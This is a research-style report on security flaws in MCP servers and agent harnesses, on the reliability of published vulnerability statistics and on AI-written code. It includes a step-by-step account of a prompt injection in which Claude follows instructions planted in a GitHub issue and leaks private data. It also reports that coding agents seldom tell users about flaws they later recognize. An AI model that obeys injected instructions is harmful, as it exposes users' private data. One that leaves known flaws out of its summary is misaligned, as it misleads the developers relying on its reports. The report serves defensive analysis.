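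If a client asked for approval after every edited description, users could get so many prompts that they would soon approve edits as automatically as they approve shell commands. A client could warn only about a new host, tool or argument, but then users wouldn't be warned when a single sentence in a description changed, which is enough for tool poisoning. A company can avoid this choice by having one administrator approve updates for everybody.

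**Registry review** can't rely on people reading every server, because the official registry gained about 525 a day in October 2026. Scanners can check them all, but in Kraishan's test 44% of the findings were false alarms, and five out of six warnings about command injection were wrong. Rejecting servers automatically on such evidence would punish many honest publishers. Some checks were much more accurate, such as those for dependencies without a fixed version, which were right in 39 of 42 cases. That is accurate enough to justify blocking a release until its author fixes the problem.

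A registry can also act after users have installed a malicious plugin. When JetBrains learned of the malicious plugins, it marked them as broken, and each user's editor disabled them at the next restart. This limits how long an attack lasts, but it can't recover a key that a plugin has already sent. It works only if the client keeps checking with the registry, which an MCP client with a saved address may never do.

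Companies can reduce the number of sources they have to watch. In November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, GitHub began to let administrators require that Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers come only through plugins. An administrator can then review one channel instead of five. But the setting makes the company more dependent on that channel. If Copilot still installs pinned plugins without checking the code it receives, every developer's machine can end up with code that differs from what the administrator reviewed.

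## Ordinary flaws in MCP servers and how common they are

An MCP server from an honest publisher, pinned to a reviewed version, can still contain a programming mistake. Most of the flaws that researchers have disclosed in MCP servers are types that web developers have known about for decades. Kraishan describes the weaknesses in the official registry as "mundane", but attackers can reach such flaws in new ways.

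### Five old mistakes

| Flaw | The mistake | The usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | The server pastes an argument into a shell command, and part of the argument runs as a command of its own | Start the program directly and pass the argument separately |
| Path traversal | The server adds a file name to a folder's path without checking where the result leads, so the name can point outside the folder | Work out the real location, then check that it is inside the folder |
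| SQL injection | The server pastes an argument into a database command | Use parameterized queries |
| Request forgery | The server fetches any address it receives, including internal ones that outsiders can't reach | Allow only listed destinations |
| Missing authentication | The server carries out requests without checking who sent them | Require a valid token |

Command injection is an easy mistake to make because many MCP servers are thin wrappers around command-line tools (*MCP Security 2026*, 2026), and the quickest way to write such a wrapper is to assemble the command as text. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* describes this flaw in the official server of CircleCI, a company that runs build pipelines. The server put a file name unquoted into shell commands that ran inside the customer's pipeline, so a specially written name could run any command there. The flaw has a CVSS score of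 10.0.

Some servers combine several of these mistakes. Bishop Fox describes mcp-atlassian, a server with over 4 million downloads that connects agents to the Jira issue tracker and the Confluence wiki. By default, it accepted connections from the local network without authentication. It also let the sender of a request choose which Jira or Confluence site to contact, so anyone on the same network could redirect it to their own machine. Researchers combined this with a path traversal flaw in the tool that downloads attachments. All versions before 0.17.0 were affected.

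PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes a mistake more specific to MCP. A server may leave a tool out of the list it shows to certain users but still run the tool if they call it by name.

### When a model fills in the arguments

An attacker usually has to send a malicious value to an ordinary web application to exploit a flaw in it, but with MCP the attacker can leave the value in text that an agent will read. Suppose the web shop's tracker had a tool for saving attachments, with the same flaw as CircleCI's server. The thief who files issue 482 would only have to get the model to use a certain file name. The request would come from the developer's own client with the developer's token, so a login or firewall wouldn't stop it. Even a local stdio server, which no outsider can contact directly, can be attacked this way.

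Huang and colleagues note that conventional applications usually validate a user's input before it reaches a database. In MCP, the input passes through a model, which checks it weakly, and a client, which doesn't check it at all. That leaves the server as the only place for a reliable check, but its programmer may have assumed that the model would supply sensible values.

How much the attacker gains depends on what the agent could already do. If the agent can run any shell command as the developer, command injection in a local server adds little. It matters much more if the agent's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, or if the server holds credentials that the agent lacks.

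Attackers can also combine tools that seem safe individually. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands unless they contain forbidden words, and another that writes files. An attacker could have the agent write a forbidden command into a script and then run the script. In another case, an agent with a browser tool opened the attacker's page, clicked its upload button and selected a private file. The maintainers first considered this outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handled file paths.

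The researchers confirmed 19 such chains. None of the attacks worked when they used only the last tool in each chain, so a reviewer who examines one tool at a time could miss all 19.

### Flaws in the protocol makers' own software

Anthropic and the other maintainers of MCP publish reference servers, which show developers how to use the protocol, and MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Researchers found old mistakes in these too:

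| Software | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server | It compared only the beginning of a path, so permission for a folder called "shop" also covered "shop-secrets" | Compare complete folder names |
| Filesystem server | If a symbolic link led outside the permitted folders, it fell back on checking the folder that held the link | Refuse access unless the real destination is permitted |
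| Git server | It could create a Git project in any folder | Remove the tool |
| Git server | It didn't enforce the user's restriction to one project | Check the path in every call |
| Git server | It passed on arguments that Git could interpret as options | Reject such arguments |
| SQLite server | It pasted text into database commands | Use parameterized queries |
| Postgres server | It let a query end the read-only mode that was meant to contain it | Accept one statement at a time, and use a database account that can only read |
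| MCP Inspector | It started programs for anyone who could reach its local port | Require a secret token and check which web page sent the request |

The Inspector flaw, CVE-2025-49596, was the most serious, with a CVSS score of 9.4. Inspector includes a helper program that starts local MCP servers, and this helper accepted any request. A web page open in the developer's browser could therefore send it a request that ran a command on the machine, without involving a language model. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw in June 2025.

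The maintainers fixed the Filesystem flaws in July 2025 and all three Git flaws by December. With both servers connected, a misled agent could have created a Git project in a folder, used the Filesystem server to write a Git configuration there, and made Git run a program named in that configuration.

Example code can remain in circulation after its developers stop maintaining it, as happened with the SQLite and Postgres servers. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* lists the SQL injection flaw in the SQLite server. An attacker could use the flaw to store a prompt injection in the database, where an agent might later read it as trusted data. Anthropic had already archived the server and did not plan a fix, but developers had copied the repository that contained it more than 5,000 times. When Datadog Security Labs examined the Postgres server, which was also archived,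 people were still downloading it from npm about 20,000 times a week.

The maintainers say that the reference servers are teaching examples and not ready for production. That justifies missing features better than it justifies unsafe code, because developers copy an example's mistakes too, as they did with Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues. The Filesystem server was also described as keeping an agent inside certain folders, so users had good reason to rely on that. The disclaimer doesn't excuse flaws in Inspector either, since developers were supposed to run it.

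### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow, IBM's tool for building agents, came up in OX Security's dispute with Anthropic because its server gave a session token to anyone who requested one. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting a chain of Langflow flaws (CVE-2026-9198) that started with this automatic login and let them execute code.

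On 28 October, IBM disclosed that earlier fixes to Langflow had not solved the problem. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that automatic login was on by default and gave anonymous visitors a superuser session. The fixes shortened the life of the tokens, which did little to help because Langflow still issued new ones on request and an attacker needs only moments to run a command. IBM gave the incomplete fix its own identifier, CVE-2026-93680, and a severity score of 9.8.

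The incomplete fix was much more dangerous because automatic login was on by default. Otherwise, the flaw would have affected only operators who turned that setting on. A safer program would refuse network connections until the operator set a password.

KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) lists three other flaws from IBM's bulletin. One, also rated 9.8, lets attackers run code without an account. Another lets a user with few privileges get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component that contains operating system commands. The bulletin covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Only 1.13.0 fixes the flaws, and IBM offers no workaround.

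### What the July 2026 audit measured

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run from eleven sources, such as package registries and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 MCP servers over ten days in July. A test program then probed 414 of them. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 flaws to the maintainers.

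The most quoted result is that 91.8% of the audited servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth can still require an API key or a fixed token, so these servers weren't necessarily open to everyone. In the third of four runs, 23% of servers (106 of 464) let anyone call tools without credentials.

The sample also over-represented servers without a login, because Padilla's program left out any server that answered the first request with an authentication error, as a properly protected server should. The audit therefore can't measure what share of all public MCP servers use OAuth, but it does show that a stranger could find many unprotected servers without much effort.

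The test program flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for request forgery, but Padilla warns that these automated counts are estimates. The 68 manually checked flaws are better evidence. They affect at most 16% of the audited servers, which is the share if each flaw was on a different server.

Some of the checked flaws also rest on indirect evidence. The server epwforge took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch the internal address that gives out a cloud machine's credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds in a baseline test. Padilla concludes that the credentials were accessible, but that address normally answers within milliseconds, so the connection could have timed out instead. Either way, the server should not have tried the address, and its maintainer fixed this with a list of approved sites.

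Padilla also counted 687 tools (not servers) that advertised the ability to run shell commands without requiring credentials. The count is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions.

Three days after the third run, 193 of its 464 servers no longer responded. Many were probably temporary experiments. Such disappearances make repairs hard to verify, because a vulnerable server may return at another address with the same code.

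### The 7.2% and 5.5% figures

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, studied source code instead of live servers. They did not scan all 1,899 servers, although they are widely quoted as finding general flaws in 7.2% of them and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

| | Hasan and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | Source code of open-source projects | Live servers on the public internet |
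| Collected | 1,899 | 640 |
| Tested | 583 for general flaws, 73 for tool poisoning | 414 |
| Selection | Projects with at least ten GitHub stars | Servers that didn't reject the first request |
| Result | 42 with general flaws (7.2%), 4 with possible tool poisoning (5.5%) | 68 manually checked flaws, 380 servers without OAuth (91.8%) |

The tool poisoning figure comes from a random sample of 83 servers, of which the scanner could handle 73. It flagged four, which is too few for a precise estimate. Even if all four warnings were correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. This wide range reduces the conflict with Kraishan, whose scanner found no tool poisoning in the registry.

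Half of the 42 servers with general flaws had exposed credentials, such as an API key in the published code. Testing a live server from outside would rarely reveal these credentials, but scanning the code can't show whether an operator has put a login in front of the server.

Hasan and colleagues report eight kinds of general flaw, but none is command injection, path traversal or SQL injection. This is probably partly because they used the scanner SonarQube. They describe it as open-source, which suggests they used the free edition. That edition doesn't trace untrusted input through a program, which is how scanners usually find such flaws. The 7.2% is therefore likely to be too low.

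### Why estimates range from a few percent to most servers

Akamai examined the way some 300 official servers communicate with databases and similar systems, and found flaws in three projects, or about 1%. Security vendors that examined ordinary servers report far higher figures. Securin's *MCP Servers Risk Assessment* found path traversal in nearly half of the servers it scanned. Practical DevSecOps' *MCP Security Statistics 2026 Report* cites the security firm Equixly's figure of 43% for command injection and Endor Labs' figure of 82% for file operations "prone to path traversal".

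Companies that publish official servers may employ security staff, while many other servers are hobby projects. Hasan and colleagues found no general flaws in the official servers they scanned. Reported rates also depend on what a study counts as a flaw. The 82% figure counts risky operations, many of which may be safe because the program checks the path first. Zha and colleagues count a terminal server that runs any command as vulnerable, although running commands is its purpose. Whether that is a flaw depends on who can call the server.

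Zha and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that the method matters, because they ran five analyzers on the same 100 servers and then tried to reproduce each report in an isolated machine:

| Analyzer | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |
| Semgrep, which matches rules | 141 | 27 |
| A language model given only the code | 126 | 64 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 |
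| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own tool | 150 | 124 |

The same servers could thus appear to have no flaws or more than a hundred. Even 124 is too low, because when the researchers removed SCAN-MCP's filters, 168 of its 519 reports were confirmed as flaws. An analyst would have had to discard the other 351.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across all 10,121 servers in the study. In a sample of 100 servers, 83% of the reports proved real, but that rate may not hold for the rest. The sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full set, and large servers were underrepresented. Zha and colleagues present the total as a risk signal, not a count of flaws. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a similar initial result of 17,558 flagged flaws in 19,000 repositories.

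The chance that an ordinary open-source MCP server has an exploitable flaw is probably well above 7%. No study has established how far above, because the higher figures mostly come from unconfirmed reports or broad definitions.

### What Pynt's 92% counts

Pynt (2025), which sells API security, claims that the risk of exploitation is 9% with one MCP server, over 50% with three, and 92% with ten. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* repeated the last figure as a "92% probability of exploitation".

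Pynt examined 281 MCP servers and found that 72% had a sensitive ability, such as running code or writing files, 13% took input from untrusted sources, such as e-mail or web pages, and 9% had both traits. The 9% is not a measure of each server's risk. If it were, and the risks were independent, ten servers would have a combined risk of 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%.

Pynt's *State of MCP Security* explains that a combination also counts if one server has the first trait and another has the second. A server that reads e-mail and a server that runs code are therefore high-risk together, even if neither is alone. *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Pynt didn't disclose its formula, but its figures are easy to reproduce. Let *u* be the share of servers that take untrusted input, *s* the share with a sensitive ability, and *q* the share with neither. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers include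 both traits is:

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n* − (1 − *s*)^*n* + *q*^*n*

This gives Pynt's figures exactly if the 72%, 13% and 9% are three separate groups, so that *u* is 22%, *s* is 81% and *q* is 6%. But Pynt describes the 9% as servers that combine the other two traits, which means they are already included in the 72% and the 13%. In that case *u* is 13%, *s* is 72% and *q* is 24%, and the results are lower:

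| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Pynt's figures | With overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 92% | 75% |

So Pynt either described its groups wrongly or counted some servers twice. Either way, its result is the chance that a random set of servers contains the components needed for one kind of attack. The probability of exploitation also depends on whether anyone attempts the attack and whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. Pynt did demonstrate such attacks, including one in which a crafted e-mail led an agent to run code, but a few demonstrations don't show how often they succeed.

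The measure is even less useful for coding agents, because they usually read untrusted content and run commands even without an MCP server. By Pynt's definition, they would start at 100%. Pynt's advice to enable only the servers in use is still sound, since each extra server can add credentials, data and flaws.

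## Whether code written with AI assistance can be trusted

The common mistakes in MCP servers are older than AI coding tools, but AI now writes much of the new code, including code for the coding agents themselves. If models tend to leave out a certain check, that check may also be missing from the harness meant to restrain them.

### How much of the agents' code AI writes

Anthropic attributes over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 to Claude. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) traces the 90% figure to the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) gives the month and reports a 45-fold rise in productivity. That rise is in the amount of code per engineer, which is weak evidence of how good or useful the code is.

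The share of code written by AI also depends on which code is counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in mid-2026 Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's production code, and over 90% if scripts and experiments were included. Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

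GitHub used Copilot to rebuild the software that runs the Copilot agent, producing 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. Each pull request therefore averaged more than 6,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one reviewer would need about two working days for each.

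OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes one of the company's own projects, a repository of about a million lines that Codex wrote in five months under the direction of three engineers. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, or roughly 2,300 lines, which would take most of the working day to read carefully.

The fastest of these projects was the port of Bun, the program on which Claude Code runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation, which contained the number of an unreleased Bun version.

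The change added about a million lines, far too many for a person to read before approving it. Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and on reviews by other copies of Claude. At least two copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was part of a debugging check. Zig performed the step in every build, but Rust drops such checks from the released program, so the step ran only in the debug build. This bug only broke a convenience for web developers, but a permission check could disappear the same way.

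### What Rust prevents

Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. A program may use a block of memory after freeing it, free it twice, or write past its end. Attackers can sometimes exploit these errors to run their own code.

Rust's compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that would use memory after it has been released. Rust also checks, while the program runs, that any position used in a list falls within that list. In Bun, Claude carried over a counting error from the Zig code to the Rust version. The Rust version stopped with an error message, whereas the Zig version, built without such checks on macOS and Linux, would have written past the end of the list.

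The Rust compiler's protection is incomplete. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all of its rules, and Bun still depends on large libraries in C and C++. Claude once wrote code that passed memory to a C library and then released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but another copy of Claude caught the error in review.

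GitHub gained less in this respect, because it was replacing TypeScript, which already prevents most memory errors.

Rust's protection against memory errors doesn't prevent wrong trust decisions, because the compiler can't determine who wrote a settings file or whether a user meant to approve a command. An agent with no memory errors could still send a developer's credentials to a stranger. OpenAI writes the command-line version of Codex mainly in Rust, but Codex still ran programs named in a project's Git configuration and approved "git show" without checking its arguments. Most of the agent flaws described so far are wrong trust decisions like these.

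### What Veracode's 56% measures

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, tests language models on 80 short programming tasks. A model typically has to complete a function that it could write safely, for example with a parameterized query, or unsafely, for example by pasting text into a database command. The prompt doesn't mention security.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as the year before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. Nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better than others (56% against 51%), while models specialized in programming did no better than general ones.

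Veracode says the 56% is an average across more than 100 models tested in four rounds, but it gives averages of 53%, 51% and 51% for large, medium and small models. No mixture of those groups can average 56%, so the 56% presumably describes a different set of models.

Veracode's failure rate of about 44% comes from tasks chosen to invite a security mistake. Much of a developer's work, such as changing the layout of the web shop's order page, doesn't invite one, so the figure is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode also tested the models alone, whereas a coding agent can read the existing project and run tests, and its code may then go through a scanner and a human reviewer. Veracode didn't give the same tasks to people, so the results can't show whether AI writes less secure code than they do.

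Short tasks can also make a model's code look more secure than it is. Many of the flaws in coding agents arose where one component relied on another, such as a permission prompt that showed a link's name while the agent wrote to the link's destination. A model that completes only one function has little chance to make this kind of mistake.

SusVibes, a more realistic benchmark from December 2025, consists of 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since. The benchmark also includes only requests that human programmers originally implemented with a security flaw. The human score is therefore zero by the same standard, so SusVibes can't show that people write safer code either.

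### How agents copy flaws from existing code

Suppose an old page in the web shop pastes customers' names into database commands. When the developer asks an agent to add a returns page, the agent looks at the old page to see how the project does things, and it might copy the flaw along with the style.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments at ETH Zurich, reported in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. Both experiments kept the agent's task the same and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

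| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 96, from 24 applications in four frameworks | 20 |
| What the agent writes | A new application | A missing part of a function in a real project |
| Surrounding code | No other applications, or up to five that are all secure or all insecure | Similar code elsewhere in the project, secure or insecure |
| Agents | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same three, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
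| Attempts per task | 3 | 5 |
| Standard for success | The application works and withstands prepared attacks | The project compiles, and an input known to trigger the flaw doesn't crash it |

The web applications were independent of each other, so the agent did not need to read the neighbouring ones. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours reduced the share of applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition, few enough that chance could explain the drop for any single agent, but all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones.

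The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects, where the agent had to understand the surrounding code to complete the task. The missing part was always at the site of a known memory error, and the similar code either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. When the check was absent, the share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 points on average, with a range of 25 to 49 points across agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

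Sun and colleagues kept only tasks that had similar code elsewhere in the project, so the average effect on ordinary work is probably smaller. The experiment also counted a solution as functional if the project compiled, so a wrong solution that never reached the dangerous operation could pass as secure. The test looked for only one known flaw per task and would have missed any others. These limitations don't explain the gap, because the same standard applied in both conditions.

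The models may also have seen these public projects during training, but if so, it didn't stop any agent from copying the flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original code in half of its attempts, but the test machines had no network access.

The instructions in the prompt changed how much the agents copied:

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings in C and C++ |
|---|---|
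| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

The request to follow the project's style is a concern because teams often put such a rule in files like AGENTS.md. A warning about existing bugs helped, but in the web applications it also made agents benefit less from secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of avoiding only the bad parts. A general request for security worked better in the web applications. It substantially improved those that agents wrote without neighbouring code, which is another reason not to apply Veracode's results to teams that ask for secure code.

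The flaws that agents copied from nearby code were mostly ones that fitted the task. Unrelated flaws in that code changed the results little and in no consistent direction, so bad code nearby doesn't seem to make agents' code worse overall.

### Agents often recognize their own flaws when asked

Sun and colleagues took flawed C and C++ solutions by three of the agents and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

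Unprompted warnings about flaws in the code were rare. Claude Opus 5.5's final message to the user included one for 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and Claude Opus 5's did for 5.9%. Final messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never included one. A developer who reads only the agent's summary would usually not learn of the flaw.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In about three quarters of cases, the agents cited similar code elsewhere that had the same flaw. A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't always reliable, but here it is consistent with the experiment, in which changing that code changed the result.

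So the agents often knew how to avoid the flaw but didn't apply that knowledge while writing the code. A separate review step would be a simple remedy. If half of an agent's solutions contain a flaw, and the review finds 70% of those flaws and the agent fixes them correctly, 15% of all its solutions would still be flawed. It is unclear how often such a review would raise false alarms about sound code.

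Sun and colleagues also warn that flaws could accumulate as agents copy one another's mistakes. This is plausible, but they tested only one step of this process, and secure code also spread in their experiments. The danger is greatest in projects that start from bad examples, such as MCP servers based on the flawed reference servers.

### What agents contribute to real projects

Several researchers have examined pull requests on GitHub to learn how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work, which experiments with prepared tasks can't show. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. A program searched the added lines of 8,933 of the pull requests for risky patterns, such as passwords in the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

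The difference came mainly from passwords and from commands that run text as code. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was five to ten times as long as those of the other groups, and this part of the analysis included only 241 of its pull requests. Within 90 days, maintainers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent.

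These results are encouraging, but they don't show that agents write safer code than people. Users may give agents simpler tasks, and many of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Searching for text patterns also can't detect a missing permission check, which is the more typical mistake in agent software.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, examined 4,762 pull requests that agents had made to Python projects and that received no comments at all. The result that people quote most is that 98.53% of these left the number of security flaws unchanged. It sounds like near-perfect safety, but it means less than that:

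- The researchers compared totals before and after each change. A pull request that fixed one flaw and added another would count as no change.
- Many of the changes were probably minor. About 60% of them didn't even affect the complexity of the project's code.
- The scanner was Semgrep, which found far fewer real flaws than the best tool in the comparison on 100 MCP servers.
- Codex had written 4,557 of the pull requests, so the result says little about other agents.

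Agents' changes appear riskier when they concern security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found that 104 (15.4%) caused at least one new Semgrep warning. The warnings most often concerned search patterns that an attacker could use to slow down a program, followed by command injection and path traversal. Nobody confirmed that all the warnings were real flaws. The rate is ten times the 1.47% of undiscussed pull requests that changed the number of flaws, partly because this study counted every new warning and didn't subtract the flaws that a change removed. Security-related changes also tend to affect more sensitive code.

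Human reviewers are somewhat more cautious with security-related changes made by AI agents. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,293 such pull requests by hand and found that maintainers took longer over them and merged them less often than other work by agents. But rejection depended more on how complex and wordy a pull request was than on whether it was explicitly about security. A short change with a serious flaw might therefore get through review more easily than a long, harmless one.

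All four studies use the same collection of pull requests, so they don't independently confirm one another. The collection ends in the summer of 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since then.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Careful human review is the usual answer to doubts about AI-written code. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, provided an unusually good test of such review in 2025 by publishing a library that handles OAuth logins for remote MCP servers. Cloudflare said in the documentation that Claude had written most of the code, and that its own engineers had thoroughly reviewed it for security and checked it against the relevant standards.

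The library still had two flaws in basic protections. In one (CVE-2025-4143), it checked the client's redirect address only when the client exchanged its code for a token, when it should also have checked at the start of the login. By then, the browser could already have sent the code to an attacker's address. An attack was possible if the server automatically approved clients that the user had approved before, as many servers do.

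The other flaw (CVE-2025-4144) let an attacker make the library skip PKCE, the protection against stolen codes. Cloudflare fixed both flaws.

The reviewers had the necessary knowledge. In the advisory for the missing redirect check, the library's lead author explained that he had known about the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but had forgotten to make sure the code included the check. The project's public history shows that he had corrected Claude's work many times. Review seems to have been better at improving the code that was there than at revealing what was missing.

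An automated test that started a login with an unregistered address and expected a refusal would have caught the missing check. Neil Madden, a security engineer who examined the library in June 2025, thought its tests were not nearly thorough enough for this kind of software. He recommended at least one test for every MUST and MUST NOT in the standard. Such tests can catch errors whether a person or a model wrote the code, even when the reviewer is tired.

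Human programmers make the same mistakes. In 2023, before coding agents were common, the login system authentik had a flaw that let an attacker bypass PKCE by leaving out the secret (CVE-2023-48228). Keycloak, a widely used system that Red Hat supports, had a flaw in how it checked redirect addresses (CVE-2023-6291). So although the Cloudflare case shows that a model and several experts can all overlook a well-known requirement, it doesn't show that Claude is worse than an experienced programmer.

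The Cloudflare case is also one of the few in which anyone can attribute a CVE to AI-written code, and that is possible only because the company disclosed its use of Claude. CVE entries don't record who wrote the faulty lines, so a count of such CVEs would miss every project that doesn't disclose its use of AI. The count would also rise as AI writes more code, even if the quality stayed the same.

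### AI as a security reviewer

AI also finds flaws that people have overlooked for years. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that its developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. This is strong evidence because Mozilla confirmed the flaws and security researchers have examined Firefox for two decades.

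OpenAI reported in the same month that its review tool, Codex Security, had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days. The tool flagged 792 critical problems and 10,561 high-severity ones, or roughly one for every hundred changes. The total counts the tool's own findings rather than confirmed flaws, and the tests of MCP scanners showed that a large share of such reports can be false alarms.

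Bun's developers use AI review continuously. After the port, they completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude and fixed what it found. They also run a program that feeds random input to Bun's parsers day and night and passes any failure to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. By July 2026 this had led to about 15 pull requests. The arrangement works well because Claude can reproduce the failures, and the same input can then be used to test the repair.

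A reviewing model can share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the code. In the ETH Zurich experiment, the agents missed between a quarter and a third of their own flaws even when asked directly, so adding a tool or model that works differently would help. A reviewer that reads code from strangers also needs strict limits, because text in a library has already led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program during a security check.

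### No direct comparison of MCP servers

No published study seems to directly compare AI-written and human-written MCP servers. The large surveys of MCP servers don't sort the flaws they found by who wrote the code, and the studies of agents' pull requests cover software projects in general. The high rates of flaws in MCP servers are therefore not evidence against AI-written code, even though many of these servers are recent and developers probably used AI to write some of them.

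It would be difficult to sort existing servers by whether a person or an AI wrote them. Some tools label changes that an AI helped write, but developers can remove the label, so unlabelled code isn't necessarily human-written. Popular servers may also have had more review than hobby projects, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison would have programmers and agents build servers from the same specifications, then test them all against the same attacks before and after review.

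## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Even a flawless harness would run a model that sometimes follows a stranger's instructions. Some researchers therefore assume that an attacker will at some point control the model's output, and they design agents to prevent certain kinds of harm even then.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that users who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three together.

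The bug-fixing agent has all three. It reads the customer's report, its machine holds cloud credentials, and its shell can reach the internet. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows all of the thief's instructions.

Willison's condition covers only theft. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete the order database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommends for build pipelines, also covers such damage. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

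If a task requires all three, someone or something reliable must supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. This exception could easily defeat the rule's purpose, since Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Meta itself cautions that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

The rule also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If an agent reads public issues and edits a test copy of the web shop, and the shop later deploys that code, the agent has in effect changed a sensitive system, even though it seemed to have only two of the properties.

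### The GitHub MCP attack

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a single MCP server can supply all three parts. The test user had several private projects and a public one, a small Pacman game. Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, connected to the user's account through GitHub's official MCP server.

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public project that seemed to concern information about its author.
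2. The user asked Claude to look at the project's open issues.
3. Claude read the issue, followed the instructions in it, and read the user's private projects.
4. Claude opened a pull request in the public project that contained what it had found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

The server had carried out valid requests with a valid token, so Invariant Labs considers this a flaw in the design of the whole system, which GitHub can't fix in the server alone. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow".

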